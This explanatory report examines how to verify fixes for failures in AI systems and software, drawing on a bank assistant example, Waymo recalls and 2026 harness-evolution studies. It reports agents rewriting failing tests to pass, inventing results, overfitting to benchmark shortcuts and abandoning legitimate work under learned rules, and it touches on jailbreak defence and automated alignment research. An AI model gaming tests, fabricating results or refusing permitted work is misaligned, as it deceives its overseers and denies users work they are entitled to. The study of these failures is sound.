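Suppose the assistant has 12 recorded failures in one month, engineers change something, and it has five the next month on equal traffic. A manager would see a 58% drop and call the change a success.

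If the change did nothing, each of the 17 failures was equally likely to fall in either month. The chance that five or fewer fall in the second month is then 9,402 in 131,072, or about 0.07. This one-sided *p*-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even that figure favors the fix too much, because it assumes that nobody chose the first month for being bad. Suppose the assistant's failures average eight a month and vary only by chance. About one month in nine will have 12 or more, and that is when somebody demands a fix. Even if the fix does nothing, the expected number for the following month is still eight, a third fewer than 12, and there is about a 19% chance of five or fewer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A fairer baseline is the average of several earlier months, excluding the one that prompted the fix.

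Changes in reporting can mislead in the other direction. Once the bank adds a notice about appeals below every reply, more customers will appeal, so complaints about wrongful blocks could rise even as those blocks become rarer. Checking a random sample of blocked payments avoids this problem.

### Keeping a comparison group

The best protection against all of this is to keep some of the traffic on the old version while the new one runs, so that a busy season or a news story affects both groups alike.

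For example, the bank could randomly assign half its customers to an assistant with a new written rule. In a month, each group might have 10,000 conversations, with 50 false denials from the old assistant and 25 from the new one. If the rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour only about 0.3% of the time. The bank has to look equally hard for failures in both groups. It also has to assign by customer rather than by conversation, so that nobody switches between versions.

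This is reasonable when nobody knows whether the rule helps. It would be wrong to withhold the appeals notice from half the customers just to measure its value.

For payments, the bank can avoid the dilemma by running the old software alongside the new. The new software makes the decisions, and the bank logs what the old software would have done. When the next merchant changes processor, the log might show that the old software would have blocked 28 payments in a week and the new one blocked none.

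Without such a log, the bank has to wait to see whether the problems recur. Sixty merchants change processor each year and a fifth of them have problems, which averages one problem a month. If the fix did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no problems in the first month. The bank would have to wait three months for the chance of seeing none to fall to 5%, so a fortnight without complaints is almost no evidence that the fix works.

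The bank should also record what caused each new failure, because different faults can produce the same symptom. If familiar merchants still have 60 wrongful blocks in a month after the software goes live, engineers should replay those cases. If the blocks follow a change of processor, the fix is incomplete, but if they follow a change of name, the fix works and the bank has a second fault to repair.

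### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repaired a fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses, but the cars kept passing them. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped.

Waymo told regulators in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had traced the original fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on to clear the road.

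Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded. Media reports of a car driving round a bus in Atlanta prompted NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, to open an evaluation on 17 October. The Atlanta incident also led Austin's school district to check the cameras on its buses. The district's drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

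On 30 October a Waymo safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the repair, a car should no longer prioritize clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release included other improvements around school buses, which makes it harder to tell what any one change did. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 vehicles already had the new software. A 100% completion rate means that every vehicle has the remedy, but the remedy may not have solved the problem.

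Austin's school district was already unconvinced that Waymo's fix worked. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

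Those five violations don't prove that the repair failed, because some of the cars may still have had the old software. In December, NHTSA asked for the software version on each car, which would settle the question. But a violation on 1 December came after the rollout had finished. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

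Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. More violations followed, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Waymo told CBS News that its performance had improved materially since the update (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The Austin school district's figures could not yet confirm this. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, then recorded five more in about eight weeks. If schools were open for five of those weeks, 7.5 violations would be expected at the old rate, and there would be a 24% chance of seeing five or fewer even if the rate had not changed.

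One of the January violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, then asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, a transport accident investigator separate from NHTSA. Waymo's November repair changed how a car weighs obstructing a bus, so it could hardly have prevented this. Investigators need to know why the assistant got it wrong, and whether an assistant's answer should be enough to move a car that has already stopped.

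In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

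The period after the repair was probably much longer than the period before it, so most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if they became less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair and 30 in the next 36 school weeks. Then 60% came afterwards, although the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. A fair comparison also needs the number of school buses the cars met, which NHTSA requested in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Still, a lower rate would not excuse a repair that left part of the failure's cause in place, so the causes of the later incidents matter as much as their number.

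Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because that period includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on somebody catching the violation. The first case in Waymo's chronology, for example, did not lead to a citation.

As of late November 2026, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had announced a conclusion.

### The same symptom on the freeway

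Waymo had a similar experience with construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. In this case, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area entered closed lanes by driving between cones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The remedy addressed both possible causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

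By November, California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company had halted freeway driving across the country. It filed a new recall for closed lanes on 19 November, before the remedy was finished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo attributed the new failures to "unusual circumstances". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the June repair missed part of the original cause or a different cause led the cars into closed lanes.

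### When the fix causes the next failure

A repair can also break something that worked. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examines repairs to four large operating systems. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, were incorrect most often, at 39%. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on those files before.

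Those rates may not carry over to AI systems, where researchers have mostly measured changes that models make to a harness. In *Harness-R1* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash received full evidence of an agent's failures on simulated household tasks and wrote patches to prevent them. Of 39 valid patches, 21 lowered the agent's success rate, 12 raised it and six made no difference. Overall success fell from 41.6% to 35.4%. With the worst patch, the agent went from completing seven tasks in a group of ten to completing none. The patch made the agent put down the first of two objects before collecting the second, which overrode choices the agent had been making correctly.

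A harmful change can follow several good ones. *HarnessX* (2026) describes repeated harness changes for GPT-5.4 on a set of real programming problems. The changes raised the model's score by 18.2 points to 63.6% by the third round, but it had dropped to 50.9% by the fifth. An operator who compared only the first and last scores would see a gain of about five points and miss the larger loss since the peak.

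A fix can cause problems that look like reasons to extend it. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna edited its own harness to delete older parts of long records. Runs became longer because the agent had lost information it needed. The model treated the extra length as useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Its average score ended 9.23 points below its starting point.

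Nobody checked those edits before the next round, and a decent regression suite would have caught many of the bad patches in these experiments. The results show the danger of unchecked fixes, but they don't measure how often fixes fail when people test them and release them in stages. The bank should still monitor whatever its fix could plausibly damage. For the new software, that means monitoring both wrongful blocks and fraud at merchants whose history it has transferred.

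### Who closes the case

The person who owns the fix should not be the one to declare that it worked. At the bank, the engineer responsible for the new software can release it, but someone outside the team should examine the evidence, and a manager with authority over both the fraud and merchant teams should close the case. That manager can also refuse to close it, which a colleague of the engineer may find awkward to do.

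They should agree on the closing conditions before the release. The bank might require that:

- the new software is live for every merchant, and the twelve hand-made links are gone;
- at least three merchants that the old software would have mistaken for strangers have changed processor without trouble;
- fraud at merchants with transferred histories is no higher than before;
- every customer whom the assistant misinformed has received a correction.

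The second condition may take months to meet. If managers judge the team by how quickly it closes cases, the team will want to close this one on release day, so the bank should record the release and confirmation dates separately. If the same mechanism returns later, staff should reopen the old case so that the recurrence isn't mistaken for a new problem.

NHTSA's request to Waymo is a good model for the record itself. It asked how the company had learned of each incident, which software version was running, what the causal factors were, and what Waymo had changed since March 2020. For every change it wanted the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old one. Few operators could answer all this from memory a year later. (Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer.)

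### Legal duties to correct and report

Some operators also have to satisfy a regulator. The main duties are:

| Law | Duty to correct | Duty to report | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 20: correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Article 72: monitor it throughout its life | Article 73: within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, ten for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
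| US vehicle-safety law | Remedy a safety defect free of charge | Within five working days of determining that a defect exists | Now |
| US medical-device rules | Remove the cause, check that the action does no harm, and review whether it worked | Within ten working days of starting a correction or removal to reduce a health risk | Now; current quality rules since 2 February 2026 |
| California's SB 53, frontier AI developers | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers responding to incidents | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since 1 January 2026 |

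An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the European dates set in the original Act. Even after those dates, the bank's classifier would probably be exempt from these duties, since the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. Other banking and consumer law would still apply.

The device rules come closest to the method described here because they require a manufacturer to check that a fix works and causes no new harm. SB 53 is mainly about notification. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, so, unlike OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, they may never reach other developers who could learn from them.

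Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to rewrite the prompt immediately should first check that someone has notified the regulator.

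## Letting AI systems write the fixes

So far, the bank's engineers have read the failures and designed the repairs themselves. A language model can do both jobs in a loop. It reads records of failed runs, proposes a change to a prompt, rule, tool or piece of code, and runs the changed system on a set of test cases. It keeps the change if the score rises, then starts again from the new version. Researchers call this harness evolution when the model can edit any part of the harness.

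Such a loop could read all 340 wrongful blocks in the time an engineer takes to read a few. But the score can also rise because the model had more attempts or learned the test cases, and neither would help the bank's next customer. Most of the evidence on these loops comes from 2026 preprints about coding agents.

### A rule in five parts

The loop's product can be as simple as a written rule. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, describe a system that learns rules from coding agents' failures. In one of their examples, an agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but it rewrote the failing test instead. The system turns this into a rule with five parts, and the bank could use the same form:

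| Part | Rule from the rewritten test | A rule for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix the code, and a test exposes the bug | A customer asks about a blocked payment |
| Do not | Change the test to get round the failure | Say that the block is final |
| Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test | The bank has already rejected the customer's appeal |
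| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again | Explain how to appeal, with a link to the form |
| Apply at | Editing and checking the project | Writing the reply |

The exception keeps the rule from blocking legitimate work, and the "instead" part gives the agent an alternative to stopping. Each rule also stays linked to the failures behind it, which will help anyone who later considers deleting it.

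Dai and Wang's system started with 461 recorded failures, many of which led to similar rules. It treats two rules as duplicates if they apply at the same stage, forbid the same action under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. It keeps one of them and combines their evidence. A general rule can absorb a narrower one only if it keeps the narrower rule's exceptions and restricts no additional legitimate work.

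When two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, the system keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. At the bank, "explain how to appeal" and "don't offer an appeal" can both be right if the second applies only to customers whose appeal the bank has rejected. The system repeats these steps until nothing changes. It ended up with 15 rules, and the agent loads only the ones relevant to the work it is about to do.

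Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks, each containing a planted trap such as a missing file or an unsafe request. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as inventing a result or changing unrelated files, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of runs that did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent abandoned legitimate work it could have done in 19.3% of runs with the rules, compared with none without them.

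The learning and test sets shared no tasks, but they came from the same collection and had the same kinds of trap, and every test run used a copy of the same software project. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules. The study did not compare these rules with ones a person might write in an hour, such as "if a file is missing, say so". It therefore shows that rules help with these traps, but not that writing them required analysing 461 failures.

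### Feedback or another try

An automated repair gives the system another attempt, and another attempt often succeeds even without a repair. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, measured this for single replies. They scored 4,276 replies from four language models on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. They then took the 426 that scored below 7 out of 10 and tried to get a passing reply in three ways, with up to three attempts each:

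| Method | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on the five "fixable" ones | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the reply and ask again | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Show the same model the scorer's criticisms | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate safety model rewrite the reply | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Verma and colleagues emphasise the difference between 96.9% and 49.1%, but that comparison changes the model as well as the feedback. The rewritten replies were also much less useful than the originals, which averaged 4.70. The first two rows isolate the effect of feedback, which added 11 percentage points on all eight qualities and 7 on the five fixable ones. This gain is real, but nearly half of the failing replies passed when the researchers simply asked again.

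Between 82% and 93% of all replies failed on each of the other three qualities: transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Verma and colleagues conclude that fixing these failures requires changes to the system's design. The scorer's standard may also be too strict.

The same scorer supplied the criticisms and judged the results, so a model could pass by learning what the scorer rates highly. Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the product, acknowledge that they still need to compare the scores with human judgements. Even if the scores are right, this kind of repair corrects one reply at a time. At the bank, the outdated help page would stay in place and mislead the assistant again in the next conversation.

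### Giving every method the same budget

Wang, Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole harnesses in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). Earlier studies had let a model revise the harness over many rounds without checking what the same number of ordinary attempts would achieve. Wang and colleagues gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Every method started from a minimal harness with one tool for running commands.

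The results below are averaged across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the agent had no tests to show whether an attempt had worked, so it picked an answer itself or submitted its last one. In the right-hand column, it could see the test results, and a task counts as solved if any attempt passed.

| Method | Solved without tests | Solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
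| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each informed by the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Revising a shared harness did worse than five independent attempts in both columns. Without tests, it did slightly worse than making no changes, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the best revised harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, about two points more than the starting harness. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from having five attempts.

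This comparison is somewhat unfair to harness evolution. Making five attempts at every task costs about five times as much for as long as the system runs, whereas the bank would pay only once to develop a better harness. A real customer's question also doesn't come with a test that identifies the right reply. A modest harness improvement that carries over to new tasks could therefore be worthwhile even if five attempts would do better.

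### Whether the fixes carry over

Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting the 89 tasks. The model revised the harness using 45 of them, the researchers chose the best version using another 10, and they evaluated it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs of each of the 34 tasks, the gain and the loss each amount to about one run out of 68. The split prevents leakage between tasks, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues also suggest that this benchmark leaves little room for improvement, because a simple harness is enough for most tasks the models can solve.

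Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Harness Compass* by restricting what the model could change. Their "generalization gate" bans any edit that names a particular task, test or private piece of code. Every rule must also state when it applies, and the model must answer the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

They developed the harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and tested it on the other 450. GPT-5.4's score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, a larger gain than chance would be likely to produce. The same harness, unchanged, also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.2% to 73.6%.

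The study includes an example of a loop overfitting to its development tasks. With the gate alone, the agent solved 62.0% of the 50 development tasks and 58.4% of the held-out ones. When Zhang and colleagues then let the agent report its own difficulties with the harness, its development score rose to 66.0%, but its held-out score fell to 55.8%. An operator who saw only the development score would have kept the change. The final version, which merged edits more selectively, recovered the loss on the held-out tasks.

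Zhang and colleagues chose the 50 tasks at random, so the held-out tasks came largely from the same software projects. Django alone accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks. A stricter test would hold back whole projects, just as the bank should hold back whole merchants. The study also lacks a comparison with repeated attempts. But its results match those of Wang and colleagues in one respect. The older method that both studies tested, which has no such gate, gained only 3.1 points on the 450 held-out tasks.

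*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* has a better safeguard against leakage. Besides held-out tasks from the five benchmarks used for development, it tests one model's harness on five benchmarks that the loop had never used. On the held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each gained about five points over a bare 49-line harness. (GPT-5.6 Luna is the model that damaged its own harness by deleting too much history.)

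On the five new benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark. The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, so a broad search that printed tens of millions of characters could abort the task. The model learned to shorten long outputs, which raised its score on that benchmark from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

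Shortening long outputs is a structural fix, and it clearly transferred. Engineers already knew how to do it, though, since Codex, OpenAI's own harness, scored 93% on the same benchmark. An operator with a decent harness should therefore expect a smaller gain. This study doesn't compare the method with repeated attempts either.

The same study shows that a later fix can break older work. After more training on a new benchmark, the model added a rule that made one category of earlier tasks impossible, and its score on the older benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. The loop had rerun 20 old tasks to help catch such damage, but none belonged to that category.

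### Shortcuts that survive held-out tasks

Even a careful split can miss a shortcut that works throughout a benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. Many answers depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars, and 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A model could write a rule to look for the unit just before the table. The rule would work on held-out questions, which use the same documents, but fail on a report that puts its units in a footnote.

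The bank could have the same problem if all its help pages put the appeals link in the last paragraph. A rule to read that paragraph would pass every stored test, then fail when somebody redesigned the pages, much as the classifier failed when the hospital changed its processor.

Zhu and colleagues' method, CHASE, uses a second model, the challenger, to look for such shortcuts. After each revision, the challenger tries to reduce the new harness's advantage over the original by changing how the tasks are presented, without changing the questions or answers. If a change also reduces the advantage on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness must keep most of their advantage when tasks are presented that way.

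In the first round on OfficeQA, the revised harness beat the original by 8.2 points on the development questions. When the challenger changed the format of the search results, the revised harness did 5.1 points worse than the original.

The researchers also created accounting tasks with known shortcuts. A rival method, HarnessEvolve, improved on the starting harness by 11.7 points with the shortcuts in place, but by only 3.0 after the researchers removed them. CHASE improved on it by 5.3 points with the shortcuts and 23.1 without them. This shows that a harness can depend on shortcuts that ordinary held-out tasks don't reveal. But because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the test doesn't show how common they are in real work.

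The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. On 21 held-out software tasks, each run five times, HarnessEvolve's advantage fell from nine extra successes to four when the presentation changed, while CHASE's fell from 12 to 11. This comparison favors CHASE, which had already adapted to the change after its own challenger found it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the Harness Compass method on OfficeQA, where it scored 64.0%, compared with 68.0% for the original harness. The test had only 76 questions, so the difference could be chance, and Zhang and colleagues designed the method for software tasks. Still, a gate that bans task names can't detect a shortcut that works on every task.

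### Long games

Whether a harness revision carries over to new tasks matters less when an agent spends hours on a single problem. Wang and colleagues found that revisions did help in long games, where agents have to discover the rules as they play and get frequent feedback on their progress.

The experiment used the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, which scores agents on how efficiently they finish each level compared with people. The agents started with a well-designed harness and could take up to 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness, and 77.5 when it used the same budget to revise its prompts, memory and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. With revisions allowed, Opus 4.8 did better on 19 games and worse on four.

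Much of the improvement came from tools the agents wrote for themselves, such as one that compared successive images of the game. In five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, at 13% for Opus 4.8 and 9% for GPT-5.4.

Because the budgets were equal, this is good evidence that revising a harness can help with the task it was revised for. But the agents adapted the harness to each game and the researchers scored it on the same game, so the results don't show that the changes would help with other games. The bank's assistant has short conversations and seldom learns whether its answer was right, so its work is quite unlike these games.

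### Automated safety researchers

A model can also use this kind of loop to change another model's training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias by retraining a model on new examples. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, extended this to ten kinds of failure, including deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). AI agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on several safety benchmarks, and tried to preserve the model's general abilities.

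The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks are stronger than a random split of one benchmark, because a method that only fit the original test questions would probably fail them.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. In a longer account, Anthropic defines the gap as the difference between the original model's score and a perfect one. If the original model had passed 60% of the tests, closing 85% of the gap would raise its score to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%.

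The people had only one attempt to propose their methods, while the agents could test theirs and try again. So the difference reflects the number of attempts as well as the quality of the ideas, as it did for harnesses. In a more direct test of the ideas, the researchers gave the agents human proposals as a starting point, and the agents did no better than without them. This suggests that the agents didn't need the help, but it doesn't show how well people would have done with the same chance to revise.

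The August study's claim covers only "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that public benchmarks can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research also includes many tasks with no clear test of success, where people find it difficult to check an AI system's work. Automated research could then produce a convincing result with a systematic error that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the August study doesn't refute it, because every failure in that study came with a benchmark.

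The bank has both kinds of problem. It can count how often the assistant denies that an appeal exists, so a loop could try many changes and the bank could check the best one on held-out conversations. It has no count of customers who received a polite, accurate answer and still didn't understand what to do. If a model wrote a rule to make replies clearer and another model approved the results, the score could rise while customers remained just as confused.

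## Why fixes for past failures miss new ones

The bank now has repairs and tests for both of its failures, but they won't help much if the next failure has a different cause. Wu's personal assistant, which already had thousands of tests when new failures occurred, shows how large that gap can be.

### Fifteen incidents that the checks missed

The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which send its owner digests and analyses. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 broader checks that the system still meets its written requirements. All of these tests and checks passed during most of the 22 incidents.

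Wu sorts the incidents by how each error escaped notice. In one, the live computer behaved differently from the one used for development. In four, the code relied on a false assumption about how it would run, and in five, the software discarded an error message or removed its useful details. Four were fabrications like the imaginary platform crisis. The other eight involved steps that nobody had carried out or diagnostic tools that could not detect the problem. One new job passed its tests but never ran because somebody forgot to schedule it, so it left no log that could have revealed the problem.

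Partway through the study, Wu audited the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught each one, why they hadn't, and whether the guards added afterwards would stop it from happening again.

| Result | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks would have prevented it | 0 |
| Earlier checks gave a partial warning | 2 |
| It lay in a dimension that nobody had thought to check | 12 |
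| Later guards would block at least half of a recurrence | 13 |

Wu concludes that an audit is "a regression engine, not a prediction engine".

The study excludes failures that a check had caught, so we can learn almost nothing from the zero about how many failures the checks stopped. The 12 is more informative because it means running the existing checks more often or more carefully would not have helped with most of these incidents.

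The figure of 13 is probably too favourable. Engineers wrote the later guards knowing about these incidents, so the audit resembles testing a model on its own training data. The system's two operators also judged the results, and one of them was Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which helped to build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. Wu discloses all this and has published the postmortems, so others can check the judgements. The study also covers only one system and leaves out any failure that was still undetected when it ended.

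In the 22 incidents, Wu counted at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. These failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the defences grew, each time in a new form. One came from a repair, a function that retried failed operations but also caused about twenty scripts to stop halfway without a message.

### Estimating what the log has missed

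An operator can apply the Good-Turing method to its incident log to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind.

Suppose the bank's AI systems had 120 incidents last year, and engineers sorted them by type. Some types occurred many times, but 18 incidents were each the only one of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about 18/120, or 15%.

We can see why by taking each incident out of the log in turn, as if it hadn't happened yet, and checking whether any of the other 119 are of the same type. For 18 of the 120 incidents, none are, so the removed incident looks like a new type 15% of the time.

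The algebra gives the same answer. Let *p* be a type's share of all incidents. Among *N* incidents, the expected number of types that occur exactly once is the sum of *Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by *N* leaves the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the probability that an incident belongs to a type that did not occur in the *N* − 1 incidents before it.

If the bank fixed every known type perfectly, about 15% of its old failure rate would remain, or 18 incidents a year. This estimate is rough: if ten other types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 25%. The estimate also counts all incidents equally, regardless of harm, so the remaining 15% could include the bank's most harmful incident.

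How often new types of failure appear depends heavily on what counts as a type. Only one of Wu's five classes contains just one incident, so the chance that the next incident needs a sixth class is about 1 in 22, or 5%. Yet in the same system, 12 of the 15 audited incidents, or 80%, involved something nobody had thought to check. The broad classes make new failures look familiar, partly because Wu drew them up to fit the incidents. For planning repairs, the bank should put two incidents in the same type only if one fix would have prevented both.

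The bank also has to count each incident once. If staff logged the hospital group's blocked payments as 28 separate incidents, the total would rise while the number of one-off types stayed the same. The estimate would fall from 15% to about 12%, although the bank would be no safer.

### When the model or its users change

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. Even ordinary software can break this assumption. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (1995), Chillarege and Bassin studied faults in a large operating system for two years after its release. They found that the mix of triggers, the conditions that turned a dormant fault into a failure, changed over time.

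AI systems change faster. When a provider replaces a model, the new one may fail on cases that the old one handled, as GPT-5.5 did on some tasks even though its average score rose. Customers may also start asking the bank's assistant about mortgages, or have their own AI agents write to it, and fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working.

Suppose the bank fixes every known type of failure and expects 1.5 incidents a month. It then adopts a new language model that causes three more a month, all of types the old model never produced. The total is 4.5, three times the forecast, and the bank could not have predicted this from its old log.

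The bank should therefore make a new estimate after each major change. If it has had 30 incidents since the upgrade, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type in the old and new logs, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 40%. That is a good reason to delay giving the assistant more to do.

### Faults too rare to fix one at a time

Some defects hardly matter even if nobody ever finds them. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), E. N. Adams examined when it is worth installing fixes for defects before they cause trouble. He treated each defect as causing problems at its own average rate. Most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which users found early in the software's life. After the code had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical user did better to fix most newly found defects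 only if they caused a problem, partly because a fix can introduce a new defect.

*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) describes a similar pattern at Siemens and elsewhere, in which each fault's failure rate is roughly a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose the worst fault causes 64 failures a year, the next 32, the next 16 and so on. Together, the faults cause about 128 failures a year. Fixing the worst three prevents 112 of them, or 88%, while fixing the seventh prevents one. If one fix in six introduces a new fault that causes six failures a year, the seventh fix adds as many failures as it prevents, on average.

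Faults that are each rare can together cause many incidents. Suppose the bank's 18 one-off incidents came from a pool of 900 possible types, each of which occurs about once in 50 years. Fixing the 18 that happened would prevent about 0.36 incidents next year, while the other 882 types would cause about 17.6. The engineers could do this every year and see almost no improvement from one year to the next.

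A structural fix can be worth making here because it may remove hundreds of rare types of failure at once. For example, the notice about appeals below every reply gives customers the right information whether the model was misled by an old help page, an odd phrase or something that hasn't happened yet.

Adams's argument is based on the number of problems, not their severity, so it doesn't justify leaving a rare fault unfixed if it could kill somebody. It also depends on faults surfacing by chance. A flaw that an honest customer would encounter once in a thousand years may cause losses every day after a fraudster discovers it.

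### When a few examples are enough

In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who look for ways to jailbreak a model. Since no defence stops every jailbreak in advance, they proposed that developers watch for new ones and quickly block similar ones too. A language model turns a few observed jailbreaks into many similar ones, which developers use to train a defence.

The most successful method retrained a guard model that screens requests. It substantially reduced the success of attacks, both similar to and different from the examples, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Generating extra examples was important to this result. The tests used models and attacks from 2024, and both have changed a great deal since. Peng and colleagues noted that the approach needs a way to detect new jailbreaks in real time, and a single successful attack could do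 serious harm before anyone responds.

In the later experiments, some automated repairs carried over to new tasks, while others relied on shortcuts in the examples.

A few examples should be enough when every future case has to pass through the part that the engineers repair. The bank has seen only twelve merchants lose their payment history, but any merchant that changes processor goes through the same code, so the new software should protect all of them. Twelve unclear replies from the assistant, however, may have twelve different causes. If so, training the assistant on them may not help with a thirteenth.

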